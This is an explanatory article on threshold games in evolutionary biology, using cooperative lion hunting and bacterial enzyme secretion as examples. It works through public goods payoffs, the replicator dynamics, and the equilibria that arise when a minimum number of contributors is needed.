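# Threshold games in biology: shared benefits that need enough contributors, from group hunting to microbial secretion

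## Shared benefits, free riding and games played by evolving populations

Many animals and microbes produce benefits that a whole group can use, and some of these benefits appear only when a minimum number of individuals contribute. Biologists model such cases as threshold games. These models belong to evolutionary game theory, in which biologists treat inherited behaviours as strategies in a game and work out which of them spread.

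Lionesses hunting on open ground are one example. Stander (1992), in *Cooperative hunting in lions*, followed four prides in Etosha National Park, Namibia, and recorded 486 coordinated hunts. Lionesses that Stander called wings circled the prey, stalking about 320 metres on average, while those called centres moved about 30 metres and waited. A wing often launched the attack, and a centre most often made the catch, seizing prey as it fled from another lioness.

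The second example is *Bacillus subtilis*, a common soil bacterium that can live on protein too large to enter its cells. It secretes proteases, enzymes that cut the protein into usable pieces outside the cell, where other cells can reach them too. Experiments in *Bacillus subtilis extracellular protease production incurs a context‐dependent cost* showed that cells that made no protease benefited from producers in the same growth environment, even when the two were physically separate. Making protease slowed the producers' growth when their food came as large molecules, but making a similar amount had no measurable effect on growth when they did not need the enzyme.

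When hunters encircle prey or bacteria secrete enzymes, some individuals spend effort or material, and others who spent less or nothing can share the result. *Beneficial laggards* (Boza and Számadó, 2010) therefore treats both as cases of one collective action problem.

### Public goods and free riders

Economists define a public good strictly, as something that nobody can be kept from using and that one individual's use does not reduce for others. An alarm call comes close to meeting both conditions, as Archetti and Scheuring (2011) point out in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*. Secreted enzymes and carcasses usually fail the second. Biologists use the term more loosely, for any benefit open to all members of a group whether or not they helped to produce it, and this looser sense is the useful one for hunting and secretion.

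An individual that contributes is a cooperator, and one that does not is a defector. Contributing may take energy, time, or the amino acids that go into an enzyme, or it may risk injury. A defector that still takes a share of the benefit is free riding. Papers on microbes often call such individuals cheats, and some papers on hunting call them laggards, but none of these terms implies a motive.

Research on social evolution also uses "cooperation" in a narrower sense. The review *How social is social resistance?* defines it as behaviour that benefits another individual and that evolved at least partly because of that benefit. The games require only a cost to the contributor and a shared result, so a lioness that stalks a zebra just to feed herself would be a cooperator in the game but perhaps not under this definition.

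Archetti and Scheuring trace the problem from David Hume in 1739, through the economists Paul Samuelson and Mancur Olson, to Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons". In Hardin's example, each herder keeps all the gain from an extra cow on the common pasture while the whole group shares the damage, so the herders keep adding cows until the pasture fails. Explicit games for more than two players followed in the 1970s.

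### The linear public goods game

The standard model is the linear public goods game. Each of n players contributes either an amount c or nothing to a common pool. The pool is then multiplied by a factor F, larger than 1, and divided equally among all n players, including those who contributed nothing.

Take five players, a cost of 1 and a factor of 3. One contribution turns into 3 units, which the group splits five ways, so the contributor gets back 0.6 of the 1 it spent. The other 2.4 go to its companions. What a player earns depends on how many of the other four contribute:

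| Contributors among the other four | Payoff if the player defects | Payoff if the player contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

In every row, contributing earns 0.4 less than not contributing. The gain from switching is the payoff of contributing minus the payoff of not contributing, given what the others do. In the linear game it equals Fc/n − c, which is negative whenever F is less than n. Yet five contributors earn 2.0 each and five defectors earn nothing, so everyone is better off if they all contribute. *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, from CORE Econ's economics textbook, describes a game with the same structure, in which farmers contribute to an irrigation system. When three others contribute, a farmer called Kim ends up with 22 by contributing and 24 by not contributing.

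If F exceeds n, the conflict disappears. With a factor of 6 in a group of five, players get back 1.2 times what they contribute, so each does better by contributing, whatever the others do. A defector in a mixed group still earns exactly c more than the cooperators beside it, for any F. Hauert and McAvoy (2024) separate these two comparisons in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*. A player who contributes enlarges the pool, so cooperators are on average in richer groups than defectors. Across a large population with many groups, that difference between groups can outweigh the cooperators' disadvantage within each group.

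Hauert and McAvoy note that one round of the linear game among n players is equivalent to each player meeting the n − 1 others in pairs. With the numbers above, contributing means giving up 0.1 four times, each time so that a different companion gains 0.6. The equivalence holds because no contribution makes another more or less valuable.

### Payoffs as offspring

Game theory began with players who reason about their own interests, which bacteria do not do and lionesses need not do. *Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) describes the change that made the theory usable in biology. Individuals are born with fixed strategies and receive payoffs from their interactions, and strategies with higher payoffs spread at the expense of the rest. The payoff represents reproductive success. For animals that learn, the same mathematics can describe how individuals tend to copy others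 who do better.

Because a payoff of −0.4 cannot be a number of offspring, Hauert and McAvoy convert a payoff u into fecundity as e^(wu), where w is the strength of selection, meaning how much this game affects reproduction compared with everything else in an organism's life. When w is 0.1, a lone cooperator among four defectors has a fecundity of about 0.96, compared with 1 for each defector in a group without cooperators. This disadvantage of 4 per cent per round is small in one generation but large over a few hundred.

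The founding paper of this approach is John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 study of animal fights, which Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) recount in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*. Maynard Smith and Price asked why rival males so rarely fight to the death. They looked for strategies that could persist under selection on individuals, whereas biologists had tended to answer that unlimited fighting would be bad for the species. They used the concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), which rare mutants playing something else cannot invade once the whole population has adopted it.

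The test is simple to run on the linear game. In a population made up of cooperators, everyone earns 2.0, and a rare defector, whose four companions all contribute, earns 2.4. It invades. In a population of defectors everyone earns 0, and a rare cooperator earns −0.4 and disappears. Defection is the only ESS as long as F is below n. (If the mutant does exactly as well as the residents when rare, the usual definition then asks whether the residents do better in encounters with mutants.)

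Some games have no such winner. In the simplest version of the fighting game, Hawks fight until one side is badly hurt, while Doves retreat. Suppose the prize adds 2 to a player's payoff and a serious injury subtracts 4. Two Hawks then average −1 each, a Hawk gets 2 against a Dove, the Dove gets 0, and two Doves share the prize for 1 each. A rare Dove among Hawks spreads because it gets 0 while they get −1, and a rare Hawk among Doves spreads because it gets 2 while they get 1. Neither pure population lasts, so the outcome must be a mixture, and finding it takes an equation for change over time.

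### The replicator equation

The equation that biologists use most often for this is the replicator equation. Its idea is that a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its own average payoff minus the average payoff of the whole population. For cooperators and defectors it becomes

dx/dt = x (1 − x) (f_C − f_D)

Here x is the share of cooperators in the population, so 1 − x is the share of defectors. The term dx/dt is the rate at which x changes over time t, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors across all their groups. The sign of f_C − f_D determines whether x rises or falls. The product x(1 − x) affects only the speed of change. It is largest when the two types are equally common and zero when either is absent, because an absent type has no offspring.

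In the linear game with five players and a factor F of 3, cooperators earn 0.4 less than defectors, whatever the cooperators' share x. A population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators has an average payoff of 1.2. After ten units of time, the cooperators' share is about 2.7 per cent and the average payoff is about 0.05. Weaker selection slows this decline but does not change the final state. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that, in the linear game, the population goes to full defection when F is below the group size and to full cooperation when F is above it. When F equals the group size, the cooperators' share does not change.

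An equilibrium is a population mix at which dx/dt is zero. It is stable if selection restores the mix after a small disturbance, and unstable if selection moves the population further away. Full defection and full cooperation are always equilibria, because a missing type cannot grow, but they need not be stable. In the linear game with F below n, full cooperation is unstable because defectors spread once any appear.

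A mixed population can also be at equilibrium, wherever the two types earn the same. In the fighting game, this happens when half the population are Hawks. If Hawks become rarer than that, they earn more than Doves and increase. If they become more common, they earn less and decline, so the equilibrium is stable. A mixed equilibrium is unstable when each type does best among its own kind. Suppose type A earns 2 when it meets A and 0 when it meets B, while B earns 1 from B and 0 from A. The two types earn the same when A makes up one third of the population. Above one third, A earns more and increases until B is gone. Below it, B earns more and takes over. Which type wins therefore depends on the population's starting mix.

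An ESS is a property of a strategy, while a stable equilibrium is a property of a population mix, but Archetti and Scheuring note that in games like these an ESS is also a stable equilibrium of the replicator equation.

All of this depends on the assumption, which biologists often leave unstated, that the game is the only source of differences in reproduction. In one of Tarnita and Traulsen's examples, defectors drive cooperators extinct when both types have the same basic growth rate, but the two types coexist when cooperators have a basic growth rate of 1.5 against 1 for defectors and the interactions stay the same. The replicator equation predicts the wrong outcome in the second case. This problem matters more for bacteria, where a producing strain and a non-producing strain may differ in growth for reasons unrelated to the shared enzyme, than for a thought experiment in which the two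 types differ only in whether they contribute.

### Who ends up in a group

The averages f_C and f_D depend on how groups form. The simplest assumption is that the population is well mixed, meaning that groups form at random and neither relatives nor neighbours meet more often than expected by chance. If the population is also very large, choosing one member of a group does not noticeably change the odds for the next. Each companion is then a cooperator with probability x, independently of the others, so the number of cooperators among them follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin.

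Take groups of five in a population with 60 per cent cooperators. An individual has four companions. The chance that the first two are cooperators and the last two defectors is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.0576. Two cooperators and two defectors can come in six different orders, all equally likely, so the chance of exactly two cooperating companions is 6 × 0.0576, about 35 per cent. The other cases work in the same way:

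| Cooperators among four companions | Possible orders | Chance of each order | Total chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0256 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.0384 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.0576 | 34.6% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.0864 | 34.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1296 | 13.0% |

In general, the chance of j cooperators among n − 1 companions is the number of ways to pick j individuals out of n − 1, times x^j, times (1 − x)^(n − 1 − j). Multiplying each defector payoff in the first table by the matching chance and adding the results gives f_D = 1.44. The same sum for contributors gives 1.04, so the difference is again −0.4.

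Random grouping doesn't fit either of the opening scenes very well. Etosha lionesses hunted repeatedly with the same few pride members, in one case a daughter with her mother, and a dividing bacterium leaves its copies beside it. Random groups are still the natural baseline, because any cooperation that survives in them does not depend on kinship or on interactions between neighbours.

The linear game does not require this counting, because the average number of cooperating companions, 2.4 in the example, already gives the right payoffs. But linear returns seem to be rare outside the laboratory. Archetti and Scheuring wrote that they knew of no linear public goods except the artificial ones in behavioural experiments, and Hauert and McAvoy quoted them with approval thirteen years later. When the value of a contribution depends on how many others contribute, the average is not enough. If a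 group of five needs three contributors, an individual's effort makes the difference only when exactly two of its companions contribute, which happens about 35 per cent of the time in this population.

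## What makes a collective action a threshold game

In a threshold game, each of n players either contributes, at a cost c, or does not. If at least k of them contribute, every player receives a benefit worth 1, whether or not they contributed. If fewer than k contribute, nobody benefits, but the contributors still bear the cost. Contributions beyond the required k do not increase the benefit. *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* (Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke, 2013) defines the game this way, with k anywhere from 1 to n. The benefit serves as the unit of measurement, so c is the cost as a fraction of the benefit. It has to be below 1, because otherwise even a contributor whose effort decided the outcome would not gain from contributing.

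The smallest game that shows the whole pattern has three players and needs two contributors. The political scientists Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward used it in 1982 under the name "three in a boat, two must row". The boat reaches the shore if two people row, and a third rower makes no difference. Suppose that rowing costs 0.32:

| Rowers among the other two | Payoff for sitting idle | Payoff for rowing | Gain from switching to rowing |
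|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −c = −0.32 | −c = −0.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − c = 0.68 | 1 − c = 0.68 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 − c = 0.68 | −c = −0.32 |

Rowing is worthwhile only when exactly one of the other two people rows. More generally, for any n and k, switching to contributing gains 1 − c when exactly k − 1 of the others contribute and loses c otherwise. The probability that exactly k − 1 of the others contribute is the pivot probability, and contributing is better on average when it is larger than c. If each of the other two people in the boat rows with probability 0.6, the pivot probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. This is larger than c = 0.32, so the third person does better to row.

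### From one volunteer to the whole group

Threshold games are usually compared with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which defecting is better whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version in the philosopher Brian Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001), two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating therefore loses 1 whatever the other player does. The linear public goods game extends this structure to more players.

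Threshold games never have this structure as long as c is below 1, because there is always one situation in which contributing pays. Which situation that is depends on k. For three players and a cost of 0.32, the gains from switching are:

| Game | No other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear public goods game, factor F = 2 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
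| k = 1, volunteer's dilemma | 0.68 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| k = 2, three in a boat | −0.32 | 0.68 | −0.32 |
| k = 3, stag hunt | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0.68 |

When k is 1, a single contributor is enough, and the game is a volunteer's dilemma. An alarm call comes close to this if one caller can warn the whole flock and calling exposes the caller to the predator. Each bird does best if another bird calls, but if no other bird will, it does better to call than to stay silent. With two players, this is the game of chicken, in which each player prefers that the other give way, but both lose if neither does. The temptation to free ride is as strong as in the prisoner's dilemma, but it disappears when everyone else is free riding.

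When k equals n, nobody can free ride successfully, since one defector destroys the benefit for everyone. This case is the many-player stag hunt, named after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) in which each man hunting a deer knows that he must stay at his post, but leaves it without scruple to chase a hare that comes within reach. Skyrms notes that Rousseau doesn't give the value of a hare or of a share of the deer, and supplies numbers for two hunters. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag together yields 4 each, and hunting stag alone yields 0.

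These payoffs describe a threshold game in different units. Subtracting 3 from every payoff and dividing by 4 does not change how the options rank. The hare hunter then gets 0, two stag hunters get 0.25 each and a lone stag hunter gets −0.75, which is the game with n = 2, k = 2 and c = 0.75. The cost of joining the hunt is the hare the hunter gives up. Reading c this way is useful in biology, because a lioness that does not join a group hunt may be stalking something smaller on her own.

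The difficulty in a stag hunt is trust. If both players hunt stag, or both hunt hare, neither has a reason to switch alone. A player who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and so hunts hare, although both would be better off hunting stag. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume, who wrote of two men rowing a boat together and of two neighbours who agree to drain a meadow they own together. Hume thought that two neighbours could manage this but a thousand could not. A simple calculation supports him, at least if the work needs everyone. Suppose that each person turns up with probability 0.9 and that the effort of digging is equivalent to 0.32 of the benefit. With one neighbour, a digger gets the benefit 90 per cent of the time. With nine others the figure is 39 per cent, and with eleven it is 31 per cent, so digging is no longer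 worthwhile. With 999 others it is practically zero.

Rowing can also produce other games, depending on the boat and the reward. In Skyrms (2009), *Evolution and the social contract*, two men sit one behind the other, each with his own pair of oars, and a hot dinner waits across the lake. Either can move the boat alone, and they arrive sooner if both row, so each wants to row whatever the other does. Skyrms calls this the Prisoner's Delight. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a lone rower only turns the boat in circles, and the game is a stag hunt. If each has a pair of oars but arriving is worth little, each may prefer to sit still whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The game two individuals play when they work on one task therefore depends on what one of them can achieve alone and on whether the result is worth the effort.

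When k lies between 1 and n, a contribution can be wasted because too few others contribute or because enough already do. The literature has no settled name for these games. *Three Men in a Boat, Two Must Row* (Ward 1990) calls the boat game a three-person chicken game. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues 2009) treats its threshold game as a generalised stag hunt. *The evolution of n-player cooperation* (Bach, Helvik and Christiansen 2006) presents its threshold games, the simplest of which also has three players, as a form of the prisoner's dilemma. *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities* (2024) uses the name "threshold volunteer's dilemma", and uses "stag hunt" for a game whose benefit depends on the share of cooperators once the group has passed the threshold.

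Each of these names fits part of the boat table. The gain from switching to rowing is negative with no other rowers and positive with one, as in a stag hunt. With two other rowers it is negative again, as in chicken. The prisoner's dilemma fits because an idle passenger always ends up 0.32 ahead of the rowers in the same boat, and because three rowers do better than three idlers. But it's the most misleading of the names, since it suggests that a player never gains by switching to rowing.

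### Four things called a threshold

Biologists use "threshold" for at least four quantities. In one paper, Pacheco and colleagues use it for two of these and also for a critical population size.

The contributor threshold, k, is a property of the task. If a boat needs two rowers, k is 2, whatever others in the population do and however much effort rowing takes.

The tipping fraction is the share of cooperators in the population above which cooperation spreads. In the boat game with a cost of 0.32, it is 20 per cent. At that share, the chance that exactly one of two companions rows is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the expected benefit of rowing equals its cost. Groups of three then contain only 0.6 rowers on average, although two of the three must row for the group to succeed. If the cost rises to 0.42, the tipping fraction rises to 30 per cent while k stays at 2.

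The plateau is the number of participants beyond which adding more brings no measurable benefit, and it is what field workers can most easily see. In the pure threshold game the benefit stops rising at k, so the plateau equals the minimum number required, which may be why people confuse the two. In real data they can be far apart, so a graph that levels off at three hunters is not evidence that a hunt requires three. If one lioness succeeded in 30 per cent of hunts, two in 60 per cent, and three or four in 80 per cent, the plateau would be three, but there would be no minimum number because a single animal sometimes makes the kill.

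A quorum is also different, because it describes how an organism responds. Many bacteria release a signal molecule and switch on a behaviour when the signal reaches a certain concentration. This concentration need not correspond to the number of cells that would make the behaviour worthwhile. A strain could start secreting an enzyme long before there are enough cells to benefit from it, or long after.

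### Hard cases

The definition assumes that the benefit is either absent or complete, but few hunts fit this exactly. Suppose that three lionesses can hunt together and that a kill is worth 1 to each of them, whether or not she took part. One hunter succeeds 10 per cent of the time, two succeed 70 per cent of the time, and three succeed 80 per cent of the time. The first hunter therefore adds 0.1 to each lioness's expected benefit, the second adds 0.6, and the third adds 0.1. If hunting has a cost of 0.32, a lioness who switches to hunting gains −0.22 when no others hunt, 0.28 when one other does, and −0.22 when both do. These gains have the same signs as in the boat game, so the threshold game with k = 2 is a fair approximation, although the tipping fraction is 33 per cent in this hunt and 20 per cent in the threshold game.

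If the three success rates are 30, 60 and 80 per cent, however, the steps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. None of them covers the cost, so the hunt is a prisoner's dilemma. Each lioness does better by staying out whatever the others do, although all three would do better if all of them hunted. A hunt is a threshold game when one step in the success rate is larger than the cost and the steps around it are smaller, so an occasional kill by a single lion does not show whether a hunt is one. Classifying a hunt requires an estimate of the cost as well as the success rates.

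A lone lion may also be able to catch prey but not keep it. Boza and Számadó note that lions below a certain group size find it hard to defend a carcass against hyenas. The threshold then applies to keeping the meat, so capture success rates alone would miss it. Defence can also be a threshold game without any hunting. *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* discusses cooperative hunting alongside the defence of a shared territory, which may also need a minimum number of defenders.

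Some goods have a threshold but are not public. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who goes after a hare gets none of the deer. With two hunters, excluding him makes no difference, because there is no deer to share if either one leaves. Suppose instead that there are three hunters, any two can bring the deer down, and only those who hunt eat. A hunter who stays out gets 0, while the gain from joining is −0.32 if nobody else hunts and 0.68 if one or two others do. A hunter therefore benefits from joining even a hunt that would succeed without him. Nobody can free ride, but at least two hunters still have to get together. Economists call a good that a group can keep from outsiders a club good. Peña and colleagues' definition of a threshold game requires that defectors receive the full benefit, so whether a lion hunt qualifies depends on who eats afterwards.

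Under this definition, contributors also lose their contributions when the attempt fails. Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, compare this rule with one that refunds contributors when too few others join. With a full refund, the gains in the boat game become 0, 0.68 and −0.32, so a lone cooperator loses nothing and cooperation has no tipping fraction to overcome. A bacterium gets no refund, because it cannot take back an enzyme it has released. A lioness who breaks off a stalk because nobody has taken up the other flank gets something like a partial refund, since she has lost time but has not risked a kick from a buffalo.

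### How biological cases led to the models

Biologists were interested in minimum numbers before they had this game. In 1973 Scott Boorman and Paul Levitt published a genetic model of social cooperation, partly with carnivores that hunt together in mind. Carriers of a "social gene" gain fitness when they meet other carriers, and a carrier without partners loses fitness. The gene dies out while it is rare and spreads once its frequency passes a critical value. This tipping fraction is how common cooperators must be in a population, which is different from the number of hunters that a kill requires.

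Lee Dugatkin's 1990 model describes members of a fish shoal that swim towards a predator to inspect it. This is dangerous, but the whole shoal can use what they learn. Peña and colleagues class this as a threshold game with k = 1 in which the inspectors divide the cost, so two fish approaching together each bear half of what one would bear alone. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry discussed events such as the origin of cells and of multicellular bodies, in which separate units came to reproduce as parts of a whole. According to Pacheco and colleagues, they framed most of the discussion as a prisoner's dilemma and then remarked that their "rowing game", a stag hunt, might be the better model.

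Bach and colleagues used group foraging as their reference case and built a minimum number of cooperators into an n-player game. They found that cooperators and defectors can coexist when the cost of cooperating is low enough relative to the benefit, and that a barrier keeps cooperation from entering a population of defectors. They concluded that results from two-player games cannot safely be extended to larger groups.

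Boza and Számadó explain most clearly why one would count hunters instead of adding up their efforts. In an encircling hunt, several animals only have to fill a position, by blocking an escape route or driving the prey towards others, and the outcome depends on how many positions are occupied. They cite African wild dogs, chimpanzees, Harris's hawks and humans as well as lions. They restrict the claim to prey that is large, fast or otherwise difficult. When lions hunt small prey, each pursues its own animal, so the same pride may face a threshold on one day and none on the next.

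Other models use lions mainly as a starting point. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner's dilemma to a harmony game* begins with solitary ancestors that must first form one successful hunting pair, and it explicitly does not aim to describe realistically how lion societies developed. This is a legitimate approach, but such a model is not evidence that lions play the game being modeled.

Pacheco and colleagues, including Skyrms, go further and conclude from Stander's account of lionesses hunting as wings and centres in Etosha that such a hunt is impossible for one or two animals, possible for three and better still with four. They read the hunt as a generalised stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma because it has a cooperative equilibrium, in which each lioness does best to do her part if the others do theirs.

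If two lionesses fail and three succeed, the third makes a difference to the group, but her share of that difference may still be smaller than what she loses by joining the chase. In that case, the hunt is still a prisoner's dilemma. The same uncertainty applies to a fourth lioness when four do better than three. Pacheco and colleagues report that in a number of species the average amount of meat per participant follows a U-shaped curve as groups grow, but that researchers disagree about whether the curve remains once they subtract the energy spent on hunting. The threshold of three is also uncertain, since Boza and Számadó put the requirement for difficult prey at about four to seven lions.

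Pacheco and colleagues also allow that in richer environments, where prides are larger and a hunt gains little from everyone taking part, lions may be closer to "three in a boat". A lioness in such a pride does best to join when the hunt is one hunter short and to hold back when enough others have joined.

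## Equilibria when a fixed number of contributors is needed

A lioness can join a hunt when she sees that it is one animal short, and hold back otherwise. Individuals with fixed, inherited strategies cannot adjust in this way. Whether cooperators among them become more common depends on how often a cooperator lands in a group that is exactly one contributor short. That frequency depends on the share of cooperators in the population, so the share and the payoffs have to be found together. The example here is a group of five that needs three contributors, with a cost of 0.2 (n = 5, k = 3, c = 0.2).

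### The gain from switching

Take again random groups from a population with 60 per cent cooperators. An individual's four companions include exactly two contributors with probability 0.3456, exactly three with the same probability, and four with probability 0.1296. A defector gets the benefit when at least three companions contribute:

f_D = 0.3456 + 0.1296 = 0.4752

A cooperator supplies one contribution itself, so two contributing companions are enough, but it always pays the cost:

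f_C = 0.3456 + 0.3456 + 0.1296 − 0.2 = 0.6208

The gain from switching is the difference, 0.1456, so cooperators increase. The two sums differ only in the chance that exactly two companions contribute, because only then does the individual's own choice affect the outcome. With three or four contributing companions the group succeeds anyway, and with one or none it fails anyway. That chance is 0.3456, and subtracting 0.2 gives the gain.

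The same cancellation works for any group size and any threshold. A cooperator gets the benefit if at least k − 1 of its n − 1 companions contribute, and a defector if at least k do. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves the probability of exactly k − 1, which is the pivot probability:

f_C − f_D = C(n − 1, k − 1) x^(k − 1) (1 − x)^(n − k) − c

Here x is the share of cooperators, and C(n − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 of n − 1 companions. In the example, there are six ways to choose two of four companions, so the gain from switching is 6x²(1 − x)² − 0.2.

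Cooperators and defectors do equally well where this expression is zero. Dividing by 6 and taking the square root gives x(1 − x) = 0.1826, which has solutions x = 0.24 and x = 0.76. Substituting either solution gives 6 × 0.24² × 0.76² = 0.1996, which equals the cost up to rounding.

| Share of cooperators | Pivot probability | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.049 | −0.151 |
| 0.24 | 0.200 | 0 |
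| 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.175 |
| 0.76 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.049 | −0.151 |

A contribution is usually wasted when cooperators are rare, because too few others contribute, and when they are very common, because enough others contribute without it. Cooperators therefore decline below the tipping fraction of 24 per cent and above the stable mix of 76 per cent, and increase in between. A population that starts with 30 or 90 per cent cooperators moves to 76 per cent, and one that starts with 20 per cent loses its cooperators altogether.

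At the stable mix, 25 per cent of groups have five contributors, 40 per cent have four and 25 per cent have three, so about 91 per cent of groups succeed. Cooperators and defectors both earn 0.754 on average. If all cooperated, everyone would earn 0.8, but a defector among them would earn 1, so defectors would spread. The population's average payoff is highest, at 0.81, when 91 per cent are cooperators. Free riding therefore lowers the average payoff, but by much less than in the linear game, where it eliminates cooperation.

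### One contributor, several, or everyone

The lines below show the direction of change for three thresholds in groups of five with a cost of 0.2. The left end of each line is a population of defectors, and the right end is a population of cooperators. A filled circle marks a stable equilibrium and an open circle an unstable one.

```
k = 1   0 ○ → → → ● 0.33 ← ← ← ← ← ← ← ○ 1

k = 3   0 ● ← ← ○ 0.24 → → → → → ● 0.76 ← ← ○ 1

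k = 5   0 ● ← ← ← ← ← ← ← ○ 0.67 → → → ● 1
```

If one contributor is enough, a contribution matters only when all four companions defect, which has probability (1 − x)^4. This probability falls steadily as cooperators spread, from 1 in a population of defectors to 0.2 when x is 0.33. Rare cooperators always do better on average than defectors, so cooperation needs no minimum share to get started, but it never takes over the population.

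If all five must contribute, a contribution matters only when all four companions cooperate. That has probability x^4, which equals 0.2 when x is 0.67. This pivot probability now rises with the share of cooperators, so any move away from 0.67 continues in the same direction until the population has no cooperators or only cooperators. This tipping fraction and the stable fraction of cooperators in the first game add up to 1, because swapping cooperators and defectors turns one game's pivot probability into the other's.

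When 1 < k < n, the pivot probability is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and has a single peak at x = (k − 1)/(n − 1), where the average number of contributing companions is k − 1. If the peak is higher than the cost, there are two mixed equilibria, and the one with fewer cooperators is the tipping fraction. If the peak is lower than the cost, cooperators decline from every starting point.

We can work out most of this from the signs of the gains from switching, without solving any equation. With k = 3 the gains are −0.2, −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.2 for zero to four contributing companions. Peña and colleagues show that a population of defectors is stable if the first gain is negative, and a population of cooperators is stable if the last is positive. The number of mixed equilibria equals the number of sign changes or is smaller by an even number. This sequence changes sign twice, so there are two mixed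 equilibria or none. With k = 1 or k = 5 the sign changes once, so there is always exactly one mixed equilibrium. The rule depends only on the signs of the gains, so it is useful in biology, where a researcher may know that a third hunter helps and a fifth does not, but not by how much.

All five thresholds at a cost of 0.2 look like this:

| Threshold k | Tipping fraction | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that succeed | Average payoff |
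|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.33 | 87% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 87% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 91% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.80 |

Where cooperation persists, higher thresholds go with more cooperators and more successful groups. But the tipping fraction also rises, so the population reaches this cooperative state from fewer starting points. The average payoff is lowest at intermediate thresholds.

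### The highest cost that cooperation can bear

In *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, the economist Kris De Jaegher found that when the cost is higher, needing more contributors makes cooperation harder to sustain only up to a point.

Cooperation can persist only if the cost is below the peak of the pivot probability. In groups of five, the peak for k = 3 is 6/16, or 0.375, at x = 0.5. For k = 2 it is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 0.42, at x = 0.25, and by symmetry the limit is the same for k = 4. For k = 1 and k = 5 the pivot probability reaches 1, so cooperation is possible at any cost below the full benefit.

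| Threshold k, in groups of five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cost at which cooperation can persist | 1 | 0.42 | 0.375 | 0.42 | 1 |

If the cost is 0.4, cooperation is possible when the task needs two or four contributors, but not three. With k = 2, the tipping fraction is 0.18, the stable share is 0.32, and about half of the groups succeed. With k = 4, the tipping fraction is 0.68, the stable share is 0.82, and about 77 per cent of the groups succeed.

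The reason is that the number of cooperators varies more among random groups when half the population cooperates than when a quarter or three quarters do. Each peak occurs where the average number of contributing companions equals the number required, and wider variation makes it less likely that a group has exactly that number. De Jaegher compares this to drawing balls from an urn. Drawing exactly half white balls from an urn that is half white is less likely than drawing few white balls from an urn that contains few.

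The dip in the middle becomes deeper as groups grow. The limit is 0.31 for k = 4 in groups of seven, and 0.18 for k = 11 in groups of 21. For k = 2 and k = n − 1, the limit never falls below about 0.37. In large groups, however, there is little cooperation in practice at the two extremes, k = 1 and k = n. With 21 members and a cost of 0.4, the stable share for k = 1 is 4 per cent, and the tipping fraction for k = 21 is 96 per cent. De Jaegher therefore regards the effect as most pronounced in small groups.

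De Jaegher connects the result with the idea, which goes back at least to Peter Kropotkin's *Mutual Aid* (1902), that harsh conditions favour cooperation because organisms then need one another. Larger prey that takes more hunters to bring down would be one such condition. In earlier models of this idea, harsher conditions made a decisive contribution more valuable, whereas in De Jaegher's model they make one more likely without changing its value.

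The comparison changes only the threshold, but real prey differ in other ways too. A buffalo is more dangerous than a zebra but also provides more meat, so the ratio of cost to benefit could be higher or lower. If this ratio rose from 0.4 to 0.45 as k went from 3 to 4, cooperation would be impossible at both thresholds. The model also assumes an infinitely large, well-mixed population of asexual individuals and a benefit that arrives all at once. De Jaegher cites simulations of populations with fixed neighbours that gave the opposite pattern, with the most cooperation at intermediate thresholds.

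The result also does not show how cooperation begins. With any threshold above 1, a population of defectors is stable. At a cost of 0.4 and k = 5, cooperators must already make up 80 per cent of the population before they spread. De Jaegher treats the size of the range above the tipping fraction as the probability that cooperation evolves, which assumes that every starting mix is equally likely. This greatly overstates the probability for a new behaviour that starts with one mutant, although in small populations chance can carry a rare type past the tipping fraction.

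A population can also lose cooperation and fail to recover it. Suppose that the cost in the example with k = 3 rises from 0.2 to 0.4 during several bad years. Cooperators decline from 76 per cent because the pivot probability never exceeds 0.375. If they fall below 24 per cent before the cost returns to 0.2, they continue to decline. This dependence on history is called hysteresis. It matters most when the cost is just below 0.375. At a cost of 0.37, the tipping fraction is 46 per cent and the stable share is 54 per cent, so even a small disturbance can push cooperators below the tipping fraction.

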